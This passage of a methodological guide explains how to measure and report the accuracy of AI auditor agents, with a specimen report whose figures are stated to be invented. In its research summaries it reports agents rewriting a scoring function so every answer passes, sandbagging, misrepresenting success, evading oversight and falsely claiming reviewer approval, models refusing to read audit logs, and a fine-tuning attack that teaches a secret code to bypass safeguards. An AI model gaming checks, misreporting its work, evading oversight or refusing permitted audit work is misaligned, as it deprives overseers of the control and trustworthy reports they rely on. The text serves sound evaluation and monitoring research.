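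The engineer tests the auditor on targets without flaws, before and after it has learned from feedback, and counts the false alarms. Suppose that practice raises the share of flawed chatbots it catches from 60% to 90%, but also raises the share of sound chatbots it wrongly flags from 10% to 40%. If half the chatbots are flawed, its accuracy is 75% both times. The auditor has only become more likely to call a chatbot flawed, but a test made up entirely of flawed chatbots would have shown a 30-point improvement.

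The table gives the results an engineer would expect under four explanations for a rising score.

| Explanation | Without feedback, or with shuffled scores | Second judge | False alarms on sound targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor questions the target better | Smaller rise | Confirms most of the rise | Stay low |
| It has learned what the first judge likes | Smaller rise | Confirms little of the rise | May increase |
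| It accuses more readily | Probably a smaller rise | May confirm the rise if every target is flawed | Increase |
| Later trials are easier | Same rise | Confirms the rise | Little change, or fewer |

An auditor can learn about the target and the judge at once, so real results will often reflect both. A team that can't run all four controls should start with the second judge and the sound targets. The second judge needs no new conversations with the chatbot, and a sound copy of the chatbot takes only a few lines of instructions. The other two controls require new groups of auditors, and neither would catch an auditor that had only learned what the judge rewards.

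## How to report an auditor's accuracy

A figure such as "78% accurate" could describe a new auditor, one with twenty trials of practice, or the best of several runs. To check the figure, readers need to know which of these it describes, how many runs the engineer did, and how the engineer decided when to stop.

### Matching the number to the claim

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate, which is another term for a hit rate, as an estimate of an underlying quantity. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would be misleading, however many patients took part. People make the same mistake when they compare a success rate from single attempts with one from the best of several. If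 each attempt works 5% of the time, at least one of 20 independent attempts will work 64% of the time against the same target.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask that a definition of the quantity specify the criteria for success, the range of goals the attacker might have, the conditions of the attack, and how the results are combined. For the refund audit, the equivalents are what makes a verdict correct, which chatbots the auditor will test, what it may use (messages, memory and feedback), and which trials count.

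| Claim | Number to report | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| A new auditor can judge the first chatbot it meets | Share of first verdicts that are correct | Many new auditors, one trial each |
| A practised auditor can judge chatbots well | Accuracy after a warm-up fixed in advance, or accuracy of a frozen auditor on held-out targets | Several long runs |
| The auditor found a serious failure | The conversation, the number of attempts, and how often the failure recurs on replay | As many attempts as the budget allows |

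One set of runs rarely supports all these claims equally well. Ten runs of 50 trials contain 500 verdicts but only ten first verdicts. If five of those ten are correct, the 95% interval for a new auditor's accuracy is 19% to 81%. Testing a hundred new auditors on one trial each would use a fifth as many trials and, if half were right, narrow the interval to 40% to 60%.

For the worst failure an auditor finds, the relevant figure is how often the failure recurs on replay, not the percentage of correct verdicts. If an auditor gets a chatbot to give one wrong refund answer after 400 probes, an engineer can replay that conversation 20 times. If the chatbot repeats the mistake in 18 of them, the developer has a failure that is easy to reproduce and study, even if few customers would ever trigger it.

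### Counting runs instead of trials

Suppose ten runs of 50 trials average 75% accuracy. If all 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points. But verdicts from the same run tend to resemble one another, because an auditor that finds a good line of questioning early will keep using it, and one that adopts a wrong rule will keep making the same mistake.

The design effect measures how much this resemblance inflates the variance of the average. It equals

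1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of trials in each run and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same run. With 50 trials and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 500 verdicts are therefore worth about 500/5.9, or 85, independent ones, and the margin grows from about 4 points to about 9.

Longer runs help very little. At the same correlation, ten runs are equivalent to at most 10/0.1 = 100 independent trials, however long they are. Splitting the 500 trials into 50 runs of ten would make them equivalent to about 263 independent trials and reduce the margin to 5 points, but those runs would end before the auditor had learned much. Measuring how well a practised auditor performs therefore requires many long runs.

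Economists have long faced this problem, because people in the same town or school often have similar results. They use clustered standard errors, which account for such groups, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies these to language-model evaluations.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the same kind of correlation in AI agents that attempted each question many times, usually 64. They use its usual name, the intraclass correlation coefficient:

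ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. These values can't simply go into the auditor's design effect, because the attempts are grouped by question and not by run. A high ICC also has a different meaning there. Mustahsan and colleagues welcome it as a sign that an agent behaves consistently on each question, whereas in an audit it means that further trials in the same run add little information.

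The grouping of attempts by question is easy to forget. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula that divides by the total number of attempts, as though all of them were independent, although they note elsewhere that pooling attempts violates that assumption. For 50 questions with 64 attempts each, an accuracy of 50% and an ICC of 0.6, the formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Accounting for the grouping raises it to 5.5 points.

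An engineer can avoid estimating ρ by calculating one score for each run. The standard error of the average is then the standard deviation of the run scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs, the 95% margin is 2.26 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. In the example above, this would widen the margin from 9 points to nearly 11. Rosu and Wang similarly averaged their trained auditors' three audits from each seed, or shared starting point, and calculated error bars across seeds.

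The runs should also cover the same kind of task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks makes differences in task difficulty look like differences between the systems. If half of the refund runs contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones, the engineer should report the two halves separately.

### Twenty audits of each model

Repetition made a large difference to what Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) could conclude in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker can use this service to remove the model's safeguards, sometimes with examples that look harmless individually. In one attack, the attacker teaches the model a secret code, and the model then answers dangerous questions written in that code.

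The auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. Other tools let it run a set of harmful requests or write programs to encode and decode messages. It ended each audit by giving a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight models from attackers and five from harmless customers. For each set of tools, they ran 20 independent audits of every model, for a total of 160 audits of the attackers' models and 100 of the harmless ones.

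With all the tools and a threshold that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor detected the attack in 56.2% of audits, and it caught every attack at least once. A single audit of each model would not have shown either result, because the outcome could easily have differed from the auditor's usual outcome on that attack.

The 1% false alarm rate is much less certain than 100 audits would suggest, because it reflects a single false alarm. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to remove it, the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The audits covered only five harmless models, which makes the rate even more uncertain. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they scored, so it might perform differently on new ones.

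More audits of the same models would reveal little about attacks beyond the eight tested. The same limit applies to AuditBench's 14 behaviours. The sample size for a claim about attacks in general is the number of attacks, just as the sample size for a claim about a learning auditor is the number of runs.

The study also shows why a report needs to state how many audits each score required. In a second design, another agent read the results of ten audits, could investigate further, and gave the final score. With access to the training data and both models, this raised detection without any false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%, but each score required more than ten times as many audits. The improvement was also much smaller in AUROC, from 0.788 to 0.843. AUROC, which Goyal and colleagues used for lie detection, doesn't depend on one threshold.

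### Testing against chance, and the price of free stopping

An auditor that gives 21 correct verdicts in 30 trials has done better than the 15 expected from guessing, but a guesser could get 21 by luck. If the engineer tossed a coin to decide whether each chatbot was flawed, and fixed the warm-up and the 30 scored trials in advance, the chance that a guesser would get at least 21 right is

p = [C(30, 21) + C(30, 22) + … + C(30, 30)]/2³⁰ = 0.021.

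The test is one-sided because the engineer wants to know only whether the auditor beats chance. The result is significant at the 5% level.

An engineer who watched the results and could have stopped at any time can't use that calculation. An e-process, the betting method that Zhou and colleagues use, allows free stopping but demands stronger evidence. A bet that the auditor is 70% accurate multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after each correct verdict and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after each wrong one. After 21 correct verdicts and nine wrong ones, an initial wealth of 1 has become

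1.4²¹ × 0.6⁹ = 11.8,

which is short of the 20 needed at the 5% level. The choice of 70% isn't to blame, since it happens to match the observed accuracy and no other fixed bet would have ended with more. After 30 trials, the fixed-length test requires 20 correct verdicts and this bet requires 22.

In return, the betting test lets the engineer continue past 30 trials, which a fixed test of 30 trials does not allow. Two more correct verdicts would raise the bettor's wealth to 23.1, enough to reject chance after 32 trials. The report therefore has to state the stopping rule and when the engineer chose it. With a betting test, the engineer should also record the size of the bet beforehand.

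Either test can use individual trials, but a margin of error has to account for correlation within runs. If a coin toss decides each chatbot's condition, a guesser has a 50% chance of being right on each verdict regardless of what happened earlier, so its verdicts are independent. Verdicts within a run are correlated when auditors have some skill and differ in how much they have. The tests can therefore show that an auditor has some skill, but not how accurate the next run will be. Even for the auditor that got 21 of 30 right, the 95% interval is 51% to 85%.

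### When faults are rare

Engineers often plant errors in half of the test chatbots, but the share of faulty chatbots in real use may be far lower. If so, an alarm is more likely to be false in real use than in the test.

An auditor that detects 90% of faulty chatbots and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones has an accuracy of 92.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Now suppose a regulator uses it to check 1,000 chatbots, of which 2% are faulty.

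| | Auditor raises an alarm | Auditor raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chatbots | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound chatbots | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 (about 27%) are right. The auditor is still 94.9% accurate, but calling every chatbot sound would be 98% accurate. So the report should give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, which lets readers work out how likely an alarm is to be right at whatever rate of faults they expect.

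A low rate of faults is realistic for some behaviours. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. These percentages are shares of sessions, and the share of faulty models could be quite different.

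If 2% of customers' fine-tuned models came from attackers like those Egler and colleagues studied, an auditor with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would be right in about 53% of its alarms. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, only about 19% of its alarms would be right. A developer deciding whether to block customers' models would need far more than 100 audits of harmless models to tell a 1% false-alarm rate from a 5% one.

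A second audit can help sort real alarms from false ones. If the regulator audited the 67 suspected chatbots again and the auditor's mistakes were independent, the auditor would flag about 16 faulty chatbots and two or three sound ones again. Mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent when the same model performs both audits, because some sound chatbots may phrase their replies in a way that misleads it every time. People should therefore check a sample of the remaining alarms.

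People also need to check the labels. Egler and colleagues found that some alarms on harmless customers' models had a basis. For example, fine-tuning on Kashmiri text had weakened one model's safeguards, so it sometimes failed to refuse dangerous requests, although its answers were not very useful. Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on whether the auditor's job is to detect attackers or unsafe models.

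### Auditors that read logs

The same arithmetic applies to AI auditors that don't write probes. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested models that read records of what other agents had already done. These models couldn't influence the behaviour they judged, so the results aren't evidence of how well a learning auditor would question a target, but they give recent figures for the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

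The records came from a dataset that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built to check its own monitoring. People had reviewed the transcripts and confirmed that some of the runs were harmless. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging cases, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and every auditor caught it.

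The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real use. Researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its written reasoning. A model that sandbags without such an instruction might leave different traces.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Suppose that 2% of logs contain sandbagging and the auditor catches 80% of it with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag 6.5% of all logs, and only a quarter of the flags will be right. If the engineer knows both error rates, the correction given earlier for a judge's mistakes recovers the true share:

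(6.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 2%.

That correction is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. With 6.5% of logs flagged, the estimated share containing sandbagging would be 3.3% if the true false-alarm rate were 4%, but only 0.7% if it were 6%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent harmless logs. Prevalence estimates are therefore more reliable for common behaviours, or for auditors with a false-alarm rate measured on a large sample from the same setting.

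Investigators already face strong practical pressure to use such auditors. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which left about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### Runs that are missing from the score

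Two of the models that Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to read the logs. The researchers named both models but left them out, because changing the prompt to avoid the refusals would have spoiled the comparison with METR's original tests. This makes sense for measuring how well an auditor works when it accepts the task, but a developer choosing an auditor would also want to know that two candidates produced no verdicts.

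There is no single correct way to score incomplete runs. Mustahsan and colleagues counted attempts that timed out or failed as wrong, since a user would get no answer from them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* gives no score to runs that don't finish, for example because they exhaust their budget. When it also excludes runs based on their results, it reports the variation between runs with and without that exclusion, because choosing runs this way can bias the estimate.

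An audit report can give two accuracy scores, one that excludes incomplete runs and one that counts their missing verdicts as wrong. Excluding the runs hardly matters if the scores are close, but if they differ greatly, readers need to know whether the auditor caused the interruptions, perhaps by sending so many messages that it ran out of budget.

### A specimen report

The following report on the refund auditor is invented, including every figure. Its main claim is about a practised auditor. It lists each run's score so that readers can recalculate the margin.

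**Accuracy of a learning auditor on refund chatbots (invented example)**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | After 20 practice trials with feedback, the auditor can tell whether a refund chatbot has the faulty-goods error. |
| Main result | 78.0% correct over trials 21 to 50 (234 of 300), with a 95% margin of 11.5 points |
| Whole-run score | 73.6% correct over trials 1 to 50 (368 of 500), with a 95% margin of 9.3 points |
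| First-trial score | 5 of 10 correct, with a 95% interval from 19% to 81% |
| Runs | Ten complete runs of 50 trials, each with a new auditor |
| Scores by run, after the warm-up | 29, 28, 27, 26, 25, 24, 23, 21, 17 and 14 correct out of 30 |
| Targets | A new chatbot in each trial. A coin toss decided whether it had the error. |
| Warm-up | 20 trials. The engineer chose this length from ten pilot runs with a different planted error and recorded it before the first scored run. |
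| Scores with other warm-ups | 73.6% with no warm-up, 77.0% with 10 trials and 79.0% with 30 |
| Stopping rule | Ten complete runs of 50 trials, fixed before scoring began |
| Feedback | After each verdict, the auditor learned whether it was right but received no explanation. It kept its full history within a run and nothing between runs. |
| Marking | A program compared each verdict with the answer key. No judge model took part. |
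| Control without feedback | Ten runs on the same chatbots in the same order: 62% correct during the warm-up and 64% afterwards |
| Control with shuffled feedback | Ten runs on the same chatbots: 62% correct after the warm-up |
| Gain from feedback | 14 points over the control without feedback after the warm-up, with a 95% interval from 3 to 25 |
| Detection after the warm-up | 121 of 150 flawed chatbots (80.7%) |
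| False alarms after the warm-up | 37 of 150 sound chatbots (24.7%) |
| Meaning of an alarm | If 2% of chatbots in use had the error, about one alarm in 16 would be right. |
| Excluded runs | One of 11 runs stopped at trial 34 when the chatbot's server failed. It had 8 of 14 verdicts correct after the warm-up. Including it and counting its 16 missing verdicts as wrong would lower the main result to 73.3%. |
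| Queries spent | 4,000 messages to the chatbots in the scored runs (1,600 of them during the warm-up), 272 in the excluded run, 8,000 in the controls and 4,000 in the pilot, or 16,272 in all |
| Limits | The engineer planted one kind of error by editing the chatbots' instructions. The result may not apply to other errors or to chatbots with errors from training. |

**Learning curve over the ten complete runs (invented figures)**

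| Trials | Correct verdicts | Flawed chatbots detected | Sound chatbots wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 60 of 100 | 33 of 52 | 21 of 48 |
| 11–20 | 74 of 100 | 35 of 47 | 14 of 53 |
| 21–30 | 76 of 100 | 40 of 51 | 13 of 49 |
| 31–40 | 80 of 100 | 41 of 49 | 12 of 51 |
| 41–50 | 78 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
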